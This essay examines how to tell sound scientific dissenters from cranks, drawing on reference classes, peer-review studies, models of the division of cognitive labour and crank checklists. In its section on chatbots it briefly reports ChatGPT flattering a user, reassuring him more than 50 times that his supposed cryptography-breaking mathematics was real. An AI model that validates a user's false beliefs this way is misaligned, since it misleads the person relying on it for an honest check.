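Counts of successes are rarer. The engineer William Beaty compiled a list of scientific mavericks whose colleagues had ridiculed them but who later proved right. When the list went viral in 2017, Scott Alexander checked its first ten entries in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He gave one point to each entry that fitted the story and half a point to each that partly did.

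| Scientist | Idea | What Alexander found | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svante Arrhenius | Dissolved salts split into charged particles | His examiners were doubtful, but a leading chemist travelled to Uppsala to recruit him | 0 |
| Hannes Alfvén | Electrically charged gas shapes events in space | Other scientists ignored him for about 30 years | 1 |
| John Logie Baird | Television | The scientists who saw it were amazed | 0 |
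| Robert Bakker | Warm-blooded dinosaurs | He learned the idea from his professor at Yale | 0 |
| John Bardeen and Walter Brattain | The transistor | Their boss stopped one project, and Beaty withdrew part of the story | 0 |
| J Harlen Bretz | A giant flood carved the landscape of eastern Washington | Geologists scorned him for decades | 1 |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar | The collapse of massive stars | Arthur Eddington attacked him, but other leading physicists quietly agreed with him | ½ |
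| Ernst Chladni | Meteorites are not ordinary Earth rocks | Most doubts faded within ten years | ½ |
| Francis Crick and James Watson | The structure of DNA | Their superiors told them to stop, for reasons of academic politics | 0 |
| Christian Doppler | Motion changes the colour of starlight | He died as a celebrated physicist | 0 |

The total is three out of ten. Alexander concluded that most of these people faced doubt only briefly, kept their colleagues' respect for other work, or belonged to a sizeable minority. Recognition took perhaps ten years on average and rarely more than thirty.

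The entries run roughly in alphabetical order, so he didn't pick out the weak ones. But ten is a small sample. If three fit, the share for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. He also relied heavily on encyclopedia articles and short biographies, which leave out many quarrels. For example, he found no sign of opposition to Doppler, but the mathematician Josef Petzval publicly attacked Doppler's principle in Vienna in 1852, so Doppler probably deserved half a point.

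Beaty replied to the audit, and Alexander answered him. Beaty thinks few dissenters are right. In a guest editorial for the Journal of Scientific Exploration, Beaty (2024) calls the legitimate researchers at the frontier a minority among a large population of "True Believers" and says no method exists for telling the two groups apart. He says he was a crackpot himself in his early decades.

Alexander's audit measured how often stories of vindication are accurate. It does not show that three in ten dissenters are right, because Beaty listed only people who were right. Nearly all ten were also trained scientists working in or near their own fields. Chladni, who was known for his work on sound, came closest to being an outsider.

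### Which group to count

Suppose a stranger sends a physics department a new theory of gravity. The share of similar theories that are true depends on which theories the department counts as similar, a group called the reference class. It could count every theory that has arrived in the post, only those from people with physics degrees, or only those from working physicists with published data. The rates for these groups could differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

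Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 in 10,000 of all the theories in the post is true, but 1 in 10 of those from trained scientists with published data. The stranger then reports an experimental result that would be certain if the theory were true and would occur 1 time in 20 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 20.

| Reference class | Chance before the result | Chance after it |
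|---|---|---|
| Everyone who writes to a physics department | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 501 |
| Trained scientists with published data | 1 in 10 | 20 in 29 (69 per cent) |

The same experiment leaves the first claim almost certainly false but makes the second probably true. Even after three independent results of that kind, which would multiply its odds of being true by 8,000, the first claim would still be slightly more likely false than true. If reading a theory takes an hour, the department would spend about 10,000 hours reading, or five of one person's working years, for each true theory in the first group, and ten hours for each in the second.

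Dissenters belong to several classes at once. In 1912 Wegener was a newcomer to geology, a class with a poor record, but he was also a professional scientist using evidence that geologists had published. Duesberg was an expert on retroviruses, but by the late 1990s he was also rejecting the result of a randomised trial. Supporters and critics can each choose an accurate description that favours their side.

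A narrower class of dissenters resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. The class "members of the National Academy of Sciences who deny the cause of an epidemic" may contain only one person, and its success rate then depends on whether that person is right, which is the question the rate was meant to help answer. Someone who puts Wegener in a class with a higher success rate because he was a professional scientist would count the same fact twice by also treating his profession as evidence for his theory.

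No formula picks out the correct reference class for a dissenter, but a reader can try several and see how much the dissenter's estimated chance of being right changes. The estimate hardly changes for another claimed proof that P equals NP, since Woeginger's list includes academics as well as amateurs and none of them succeeded. Judgments of continental drift in 1912 had to depend more on the evidence from rocks and glaciers, because the choice of class changes that estimate a great deal.

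### What chatbots changed

Physics departments can't spend an hour on every theory they are sent. Suppose they receive 100,000 theories, 90 of them from trained scientists with published data, and the invented rates above hold. On average, 10 theories would be true, 9 of them among the 90. Physicists used to be able to pick out most of the 90 at a glance, because few untrained people could produce a paper with the right vocabulary, equations and references.

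Chatbots have made that glance less useful. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times in August 2025 on a recruiter near Toronto who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He sensibly asked the chatbot for a reality check, more than 50 times, but it kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the discovery only after Gemini, a rival chatbot, told him that the chance it was real was close to zero.

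At the end of October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, because chatbots had made such papers quick to write. This is evidence that authors of every kind are writing more, though it doesn't show how many amateur theories there are. But if false theories now come with polished papers nearly as often as true ones, a polished paper is almost no evidence that its theory is true.

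Chatbots have also helped amateurs get things right. In January 2026 two enthusiasts without research posts used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to find a proof for problem 728 on a public list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A second AI system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Specialists had paid little attention to many of the questions on the list, so this was a far easier target than Fermat's Last Theorem or P versus NP.

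A proof written in Lean largely removes the need for a reference class, because a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but after that it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor or a recruiter. If the proofs on Woeginger's list had had to be written in Lean, the computer would have rejected the faulty steps and specialists would not have had to argue about them. With a new theory of gravity, a computer can check the algebra but not whether the theory describes the world.

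## How science treats good ideas that come from outside

Economists and sociologists have studied how fields treat good ideas from unfamiliar sources, which can't be learned by counting failed proofs and vindicated mavericks. Their studies use thousands of papers at a time. But nearly all the "outsiders" in these samples are trained scientists from another specialty, and few of them contradicted anyone, so the results are only indirect evidence of how fields treat untrained people who reject a consensus.

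### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in the academic life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find other papers on each researcher's recent topics, which produced 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist had not died.

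The two sets of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths. Afterwards, the number of papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The rise was largest, at about 38 per cent, among papers that later reached the top 1 per cent by citations. There was no increase among papers in the least-cited quarter.

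Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer research and relied less on the dead scientist's papers. The stars don't seem to have kept them out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the federal panels that award grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think newcomers were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support, they found that entry rose by 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only 4 per cent after the deaths of the others.

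This is good evidence that a dominant scientist affects who works on a subject, but weaker evidence that such people block correct ideas. Citations measure attention, and the newcomers mostly did not overturn the subfield's accepted views. They also didn't publish more in total, so each paper they wrote in the subfield probably replaced one they would have written elsewhere. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They left that judgement out of the published abstract, and in the article they called the effect on social welfare ambiguous. They also measured outsider status only for authors with posts at American medical schools, so the outsiders they identified were professors from other specialties.

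### Papers that journals rejected

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004 and counted the citations each received wherever it was eventually published. The journals generally judged well. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they rejected after review, and papers that reviewers scored low also tended to receive fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

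Such journals accept so few papers that they could easily have rejected all 14 by chance. If they had drawn 6 per cent of submissions by lot, the probability of rejecting all 14 would have been 0.94¹⁴, or 42 per cent. The rejections suggest that editors couldn't pick out the most influential papers, but they don't show that editors were biased against them. Some of the 14 may also have improved after they were rejected, because authors often revise a paper before trying another journal.

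Other studies are more favourable to journals. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received, on average, only 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by a journal of social simulation averaged about 14 citations when they appeared in other journals, compared with 34 for the papers it accepted. The journal's own readership could explain some of that gap.

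None of these studies recorded which manuscripts were unorthodox. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues came closer in 2016, when they had 142 medical researchers score 150 short grant proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that combined topics in ways the literature had not. Since nobody carried out all 150 projects, we can't tell whether the reviewers were prejudiced against novelty or had learned from experience that such projects tend to fail. Editors who reject papers without review rely on similar judgements. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, several editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they screened the same submissions, because they had different ideas of what was novel or interesting.

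### Solvers from distant fields

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer cash prizes for solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) analysed 166 of these problems from 26 firms. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them and declared 49 of the problems solved. In one case, toxicologists could not work out the significance of an abnormality they had seen in a research programme. A protein crystallographer explained it using methods routine in her field.

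Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. According to the paper, each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out the 36 people who had worked in teams. Women also won more often than men, with 7 of the 32 women winning (22 per cent) compared with 32 of the 288 men (11 per cent). Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to women's position on the margins of science, but they also found that women were less likely to enter, so those who did may have been more confident in their solutions.

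The contests also favoured outsiders from the start. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, so few were left that specialists could solve. And most of the solvers were trained researchers rather than amateurs, since 65 per cent had doctorates.

Research on much larger samples seems at first to conflict. In 2023 Feng Shi and James Evans reported in Nature Communications that papers with surprising combinations of ideas are more likely to be highly cited, and typically come from researchers publishing outside their own discipline. In 2025 Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in Nature that they had found a "pivot penalty" in millions of papers and patents: the further researchers moved from their previous work, judging by the journals they cited, the less likely their new paper was to become a hit. The penalty had grown over five decades, and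 it also affected scientists who switched to Covid-19 research.

Both findings can be true. Suppose newcomers to a field write 10,000 papers, and 60 of those papers are among the field's 100 most surprising successes. Most of the successes would come from newcomers, but a newcomer's paper would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of being one.

### Who accepts a new theory

The historian Frank Sulloway studied which scientists welcome radical ideas. For Born to Rebel (1996), he collected data on nearly 4,000 scientists who had taken sides in 28 controversies, from Copernicus's theory to continental drift. He asked more than a hundred historians to help judge where the scientists stood. His main finding was that younger siblings were about twice as likely as firstborns to support a new theory. He attributed this to firstborns identifying with their parents while younger siblings look for a different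 role in the family.

Critics disputed the data and the explanation. Frederic Townsend tried to reconstruct the analysis from the information in Sulloway's book and reported that he could not reproduce important results. Sulloway rejected the criticism. Larger studies of living people have since made the explanation doubtful. In 2015 Julia Rohrer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle examined more than 20,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany and found almost no connection between birth order and personality, including imagination and openness to new experience. These studies remove the main reason for expecting Sulloway's historical claim to be true, but they don't directly refute it because they didn't cover scientific revolutions.

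Planck's idea that older scientists resist new ideas longer has little support. Azoulay and colleagues cite three earlier studies that tested whether established scientists were slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, and report that the evidence was weak.

Even if Sulloway was right that younger siblings are more open to new theories, they also tended to support phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, which was one of the controversies he studied. People who are quick to accept new theories will accept more false ones as well as more true ones. Whether such people help a field depends on what happens when its members disagree about what to work on.

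### Dividing the work

In The Division of Cognitive Labor (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that a scientific community may do better if its members don't all work on the theory most likely to be true. The first few researchers on a promising theory achieve a lot, but the twentieth mostly repeats what the others are doing.

An invented example shows how this works. A field of 20 researchers has two rival theories. Theory A has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and theory B has the other 10 per cent. Anyone who works on the true theory has a 20 per cent chance of proving it, independently of the rest. If n researchers work on A, the chance that the field finds the truth is

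0.9 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰⁻ⁿ)

| Working on A | Working on B | Chance of finding the truth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 89.0 |
| 18 | 2 | 92.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 93.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 89.3 |

The chance of success is highest when a quarter of the researchers work on theory B, even though it is probably false. The first researcher on B raises that chance by two percentage points, while the twentieth on A raises it by only about a quarter of a point.

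By the same calculation, nobody should work on B if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, because the first researcher to do so would add 0.02 points, much less than the twentieth adds on A. With these figures, B is worth a first researcher only if its chance of being true is above about 1.4 per cent. The model therefore does not justify dissent in general, and most of the theories that strangers send to physics departments would fall far below that threshold.

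Kitcher thought that ambition could help spread researchers across theories, because someone who joins a small group gets a larger share of the credit if it succeeds. But in the example, a researcher among 20 on theory A can expect about 4.4 per cent of the credit for a discovery, while one who works alone on B can expect 2 per cent, so an ambitious researcher would stay on A. In a field of 50, the expected share on A drops to 1.8 per cent, and an ambitious researcher would switch to B. A small field may have to depend on overconfident researchers, who wrongly believe that B is the better theory, to do the work it needs on B.

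### When everyone hears the same bad luck

In Kitcher's model the researchers know how likely each theory is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied groups that have to find out, using a model that two economists had developed. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who are choosing between two drugs:

1. The old drug works 50 per cent of the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9.
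2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes it if it seems more likely than not to be the better one.
3. In each round, every doctor treats a batch of patients and shares the results with the colleagues he or she is connected to. They all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. A doctor who has gone back to the old drug produces no new evidence about the new one. If they all go back, the group is stuck with the worse drug for good.

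Misleading results are common because the drugs are so similar. If a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, there is a 46 per cent chance that it will work for fewer than 500 of them, which counts as evidence against it. When every doctor sees everyone else's results, a few such batches can lead the whole group to abandon the drug. When each doctor hears from only two others, some are likely to miss the bad results and keep using it, and their later results can persuade the rest to try it again. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were slower to agree but more likely to be right.

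Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Sparse connections helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the drugs. In other conditions they only slowed the group down. If the new drug works 55 per cent of the time, for instance, the chance that a batch of 1,000 will point the wrong way is less than 1 in 1,000, so there are hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading. In an earlier version of their paper, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". A separate simulation, *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), also found limited danger. Groups settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them on harder problems and with everyone connected.

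This criticism weakens the argument for isolation more than the argument for dissenters. A group gets stuck on the worse option because everyone stops collecting evidence on the better one. Zollman showed in 2010 that stubbornness can also prevent this, if some researchers start with views so firm that a few bad results don't change their minds. They can keep testing the unpopular option while sharing everything they find.

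Stubbornness helps only while people still listen to one another. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models researchers who trust evidence less when it comes from people whose beliefs differ from their own. Groups can then split permanently, with one side ignoring the data that would correct it. Pressure to agree can also lead people to hide what they really think. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which this makes stated opinions especially uninformative when everyone is linked to one central person.

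### Worth testing and worth believing

Both models support a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977 between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Whether to believe a claim depends on how likely it is to be true, but whether it is worth testing also depends on costs and benefits. A test pays for itself on average if

chance the claim is true × chance the test would detect it × value of knowing > cost of the test

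Suppose a proposed treatment has a 2 per cent chance of working, a trial would detect a real effect 70 per cent of the time, and a new treatment would be worth £100 million. The trial's expected benefit is £1.4 million, so it is worth running at a cost of £1 million, even though it will probably fail.

They should also be careful if the trial succeeds. If it gives a positive result for 5 per cent of useless treatments, then out of 1,000 treatments like the one being tested, 14 would work and test positive, and 49 would test positive by luck. A treatment that passed would still have only a 22 per cent chance of working, which would justify a second trial but not giving the drug to patients.

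Dissenters and their critics often argue past each other because they confuse whether a claim is likely to be true with whether it is worth testing. A dissenter who obtains funding may present it as a sign that experts are starting to agree, and a specialist who is sure that a claim is false may conclude that no one should investigate it. American geologists made this latter mistake about continental drift. People can also agree on a claim's chances but disagree about whether to test it, because they value the possible discovery differently or because some of them would have to fund the test from their own budgets.

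### Wasted effort and paid doubt

Each new test of the same claim is less useful than the last. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested, on the basis of 12 children, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism. Parents were frightened, so a large study was worthwhile. In 2002 Danish researchers reported on 537,303 children and found no more autism among those who had received the vaccine. In 2019 another Danish study, of 657,461 children, found the same. It also checked children with a higher risk of autism, such as those with an autistic sibling. But a determined critic can always propose another subgroup, and researchers who test it have less time to find out what does cause autism.

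Some dissent comes from people who benefit from delay. In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into the health effects of smoking. The committee they set up chose Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist, as its scientific director. Little seems to have sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer, and much of the research he funded was sound, but much of it concerned other possible causes. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

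The tobacco companies could also use the arguments for tolerating dissent. Smoking was not the only possible cause of lung cancer, and a field does need some people to investigate unpopular explanations. But Kitcher's argument is about where the next researcher would be most useful, whereas the companies chose projects for their effect on public opinion, so they had no reason to stop when the alternatives failed.

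An interested party can mislead people without faking any data. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner added a propagandist to Zollman's model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. The propagandist shares only results that happen to favour the wrong answer. Policymakers who hear from both the propagandist and the scientists can end up believing that answer, even while the scientists reach the right one. Small studies make this easier. With the two nearly equal drugs, 46 of every 100 batches point the wrong way, so the maker of the old drug could circulate dozens of honest studies in its favour. A policymaker who insisted on seeing all 100 would usually find that together they favoured the new drug.

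## Signs that might tell a sound dissenter from a crank

Most people don't have time to examine the evidence for every unorthodox claim, so they often judge the dissenter instead. Since the 1950s, scientists and sceptics have proposed dozens of markers, which are features visible at the time and meant to separate sound dissenters from cranks. Many markers concern the dissenter's personality, and these are among the least reliable.

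### Personality

The best-known list is in Martin Gardner's *In the Name of Science* (1952), a survey of fringe theories that grew out of an article called "The Hermit Scientist", as Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) recounts. Gardner, an American writer, began with isolation. His typical crank does not send papers to recognised journals, or sends them and gets rejected for reasons that are nearly always excellent. He lectures to societies he founded himself. Gardner then described five traits that he attributed to paranoia. The crank

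- considers himself a genius;
- regards his colleagues as blockheads;
- believes that the establishment is persecuting him, and compares himself to Galileo or Pasteur;
- attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories;
- often writes in a jargon of his own invention.

Gardner hoped readers would learn to recognise a crank at first meeting, as an experienced doctor recognises an illness. He explained that arguing with a crank is a poor test, because a clever one has heard every objection before and has an answer ready. George Bernard Shaw described a meeting at which a speaker who believed that the Earth is flat silenced everyone who challenged him.

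Several of the traits Gardner lists also fit people who were right. Science-Based Medicine's *The Case of John Lykoudis Revisited* notes that Galileo gave the Pope's words to a character called Simplicio. Semmelweis called an opponent a murderer, and Barry Marshall called his critics the "Acid Mafia". Anyone who defies colleagues for years probably needs unusual self-confidence, and complaints of persecution are sometimes accurate. Isolation is a better sign of a crank, because people who work alone seldom hear the objections that would improve or refute their theories.

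The mathematical physicist John Baez, who had moderated an online physics discussion group, turned such traits into a half-serious scoring system. *The Crackpot Index* starts each theory at minus 5 points and adds points for 36 kinds of offence. A statement widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, a logically inconsistent one adds 3, and comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40. Restall (2003), a logician, wrote in *A Crackpot Index* that the low score for inconsistency warmed his heart.

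Most items in Baez's crackpot index describe how crank letters sound, which helps someone sort a lot of mail but is little help in judging an unusual case. Two items concern the theory itself. The index adds 50 points for a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete, testable predictions, and 5 points for each false or empty statement that its author repeats after a careful correction.

Other writers look at what a dissenter chooses to argue about. The surgeon David Gorski, in Science-Based Medicine's *Quoth quacks*, treats hostility to the very idea of a scientific consensus as a warning sign. In Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point*, the neuroscientist Matthew Nolan criticizes people who rely on their right to dissent instead of on the merits of their opinions. Both have a point, since someone with a good experiment would normally rather talk about that.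 But a dissenter whose paper a journal has rejected unread has to complain about the journal first.

### Signs in the work itself

In December 1953, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinning chemist at General Electric, gave a talk about honest scientists who fool themselves. A colleague later transcribed it as Langmuir (1968), *Pathological Science*.

One of Langmuir's cases was a 1929 experiment at Columbia University by Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes. They claimed that particles from radioactive polonium captured electrons only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in the dark. Langmuir visited the laboratory and whispered to the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. After that, Barnes's counts were unrelated to the voltage, and about half of his twelve readings were right. When Langmuir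 told Barnes that he had never measured anything, Barnes immediately replied that there must be gas in the tube.

Langmuir listed six symptoms that he had found in several such episodes:

- A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and making the cause stronger changes almost nothing.
- The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect.
- The researchers claim great accuracy.
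- They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
- Supporters grow to about half as numerous as critics or more, "somewhere near 50%", and then dwindle to nothing.

The first symptom, a large effect from a tiny cause, is a good warning in physics but a bad one in medicine. Semmelweis believed that a trace of matter on a doctor's hand could kill a woman, and Carl Levy in Copenhagen rejected this because the amount was so small. Duesberg similarly argued that HIV was active in too few cells to do any damage. Both objections failed because germs multiply, so a tiny dose can do as much harm as a large one. Wegener was right that Greenland moves, even though he showed the second and third symptoms when he gave its speed in metres a year from measurements that were nearly all error.

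Even a good test can mislead. In the 1930s Fred Allison of Alabama announced the discovery of new elements that he had not detected, using a method of chemical analysis that depended on judging the brightness of flashes. The American Chemical Society had stopped accepting papers on the method, but it made one last exception for a paper on a test in which Allison correctly identified all of the 20 or 30 solutions that faculty members had prepared with secret labels. Langmuir could not explain this result. Nobody could reproduce the method reliably, which suggests that one successful blind test is not enough, particularly when the person who reports it wasn't there.

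Gruenberger (1962), in *A Measure for Crackpots*, tried to combine the two approaches in a 13-item checklist. It includes ways of testing a claim, such as controlled experiments and public verifiability, and attitudes such as humility and paranoia. One item is the "Fulton non sequitur", named after the steamboat builder people supposedly laughed at. It appears to be an early name for the Galileo gambit. Gruenberger applied the list to a recognised scientist, a discredited crackpot and the advocates of extrasensory perception, whose status he considered open.

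Steven Novella looks almost entirely at procedure. In his open letter to cranks on The NESS, he contrasts them with the physicists who seemed to have detected neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011. The physicists assumed, correctly, that they had made a mistake, and they asked for help finding it. He adds that a theory its author can't explain coherently is often incoherent. His advice would have improved almost anyone's research, though asking experts to find the mistake works only if some of them reply.

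### Boredom and refutation

In his Slate Star Codex essay on contrarians, Scott Alexander suggests a marker based on how the field responds to a dissenter. He noticed that cranks seemed to meet violent opposition, while sound contrarians met something close to boredom. Biologists have written many books against creationism, but hardly any developmental psychologists bothered to attack Judith Rich Harris, who argued that parenting style matters much less than people think. Alexander also observes that credentials don't separate sound contrarians from crackpots. Andrew Wakefield, for example, had published immunological research before his work started the scare over vaccines and autism.

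Gardner had noticed nearly the opposite. He wrote that reputable scientists don't even know a crank exists unless the crank gets publicity. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 cranks and 20 sound contrarians, and specialists publish refutations of 20 of the cranks and 4 of the contrarians:

| | Refuted | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Sound contrarians | 4 | 16 |
| Cranks | 20 | 980 |
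| Share who are sound (per cent) | 17 | 1.6 |

With these figures, being ignored is a slightly bad sign and drawing a refutation is a fairly good one. Alexander's observation may still hold among dissenters with a large audience, because specialists are more likely to organise a reply when the public believes something false and dangerous. He admits that it isn't a great heuristic.

Alexander's essay contains a better sign. Some contrarians build a new account from existing findings that their field has neglected. Others claim to have discovered an effect and keep claiming it after specialists have looked for it and found nothing. He considers the first habit a mild warning, since it also produces elaborate nonsense about lost civilisations, and the second a much more serious one.

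### Eight markers and seven cases

Most of the useful proposals reduce to eight markers. The dissenter

1. knows the field's evidence, including the evidence that seems to go against the claim;
2. proposes a test that could fail;
3. corrects errors when someone points them out;
4. has the support of some specialists who have judged the evidence for themselves;
5. gains better evidence over time;
6. explains why the experts missed the point, in a way that others can check;
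7. limits the claim to what the evidence supports;
8. contradicts the field's explanations but not its measurements.

The eighth sign comes from a reader of Science-Based Medicine whom Kimball Atwood quotes with approval. The reader argued that an idea is implausible if it conflicts with earlier data, but not merely because it conflicts with how scientists had explained those data.

The scores below use only what people could have known in the year shown. A dissenter gets 1 for meeting a marker, ½ for partly meeting it and 0 for failing it. Duesberg appears twice because the evidence against him changed so much.

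| Marker | Galileo, 1632 | Semmelweis, 1850 | Wegener, 1928 | Marshall and Warren, 1984 | Lykoudis, 1967 | Velikovsky, 1963 | Duesberg, 1989 | Duesberg, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the evidence | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposes a test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Corrects errors | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Has some specialists' support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
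| Gains evidence | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the experts' mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limits the claim | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Fits the measurements | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6½ | 6½ | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Many of these scores are debatable. Galileo gets a point for proposing a test because his *Dialogue* recommends looking for parallax in pairs of stars that appear close together, but he gets none for correcting errors because he never gave up his theory of the tides. Wegener called drift a working hypothesis, which counts as limiting the claim, but then published speeds that his data could not support. Velikovsky argued that scholars had overlooked the catastrophes because humanity had repressed the memory of them, but nobody could check this explanation.

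A dissenter's score also depends on the year chosen for judging it. At the end of 1847, Semmelweis would have lost the point for gaining evidence, because deaths with chlorine in use were no lower than in the first three months of that year. Ten years later, his temper would not have lowered his score, because none of the eight markers concerns manners.

### Lykoudis and Duesberg

The scores rank the dissenters roughly in the right order, with two large exceptions. Lykoudis scores only 2 out of 8, though he was right that infection causes ulcers. Duesberg, who was wrong about AIDS, scores as high as Galileo as of 1989.

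Lykoudis's low score fairly reflects the evidence he offered. He had no control groups and no organism to show. In a comment reprinted by Science-Based Medicine, Novella concludes from the case that process matters more than whether someone turns out to be correct. That is a sound rule for deciding whom to believe, but it doesn't mean the bacteria were unlikely to be there, because a doctor's methods don't affect what causes ulcers.

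Lykoudis earned his only full point for proposing a trial, which the cancer doctor Nicholas Gonzalez also did. Gonzalez eventually got a trial of his treatment for pancreatic cancer, with results published in 2010. Patients who chose his treatment lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. The patients weren't assigned at random, so the gap may partly reflect who chose which treatment, but it doesn't support his claims. Lykoudis never got trial results, which might have set him apart.

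Duesberg's early score is harder to dismiss. In 1989 he knew the literature as well as his opponents did, and his point about the definition of AIDS plausibly explained how they could all be mistaken. A careful reader who considered his case that year made no obvious error. He diverged from the other high scorers later, as his total fell from 5 in 1989 to 1 in 2000 while researchers answered his questions and he kept asking them. Correcting errors and gaining evidence are therefore more informative than the other signs, but they take time to observe, so they can't help with a claim that is a month old.

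Laypeople need these markers most but cannot apply some of them, because it takes expertise to judge whether a dissenter knows a field's evidence or contradicts its measurements. But almost anyone can find out whether a dissenter has ever withdrawn a mistaken claim or named a result that would change his or her mind.

A claim can show all eight markers and still probably be false if it was improbable enough to begin with. Suppose that each marker doubles the odds that a claim is true and that the eight are independent. Together they multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256, which raises a 1 in 10 chance of being true to about 97 per cent, but a 1 in 10,000 chance to only 2.5 per cent. The true multiplier would probably be a good deal smaller because the markers overlap. For example, a dissenter who finds better evidence will usually win over more specialists too.

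### Would the field have corrected the error?

One can judge the field rather than the dissenter, by asking whether its specialists would have found and fixed the mistake if there was one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on rationality and AI, develops this approach in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses the stock market as an example of a system that corrects its own mistakes. Anyone who notices that a large company's shares are mispriced can profit by trading on it, and the trade moves the price towards its correct value. Thousands of clever people with fast computers are looking for such errors, so an amateur who thinks he has found one should suspect that he is wrong.

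Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was holding back the economy by creating too little money. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who knew better couldn't profit either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. An error could persist in those conditions even if many people knew about it, so he didn't find it strange that an amateur could be right when the bank was wrong.

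A friend asked Yudkowsky how he could claim to know this, when Japan also had an ageing population and heavily regulated markets, and when he had been wrong to endorse Gary Taubes's theory of obesity. Yudkowsky replied that he had read economists who disagreed with the Bank of Japan and decided they were right, rather than working out the criticism himself. In 2013 the bank changed course and began creating far more money, and he reports that real output then grew by 2.3 per cent after a trend of decline.

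The example is weaker than it sounds, and he calls it cherry-picked himself. Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was siding with one group of experts against another. Japan's output had also grown in 2012, before the change, and it hardly grew in 2014, when the government raised the sales tax. More importantly, he still had to choose which economists to trust. This is Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts again, and knowing that a central bank has poor incentives doesn't solve it.

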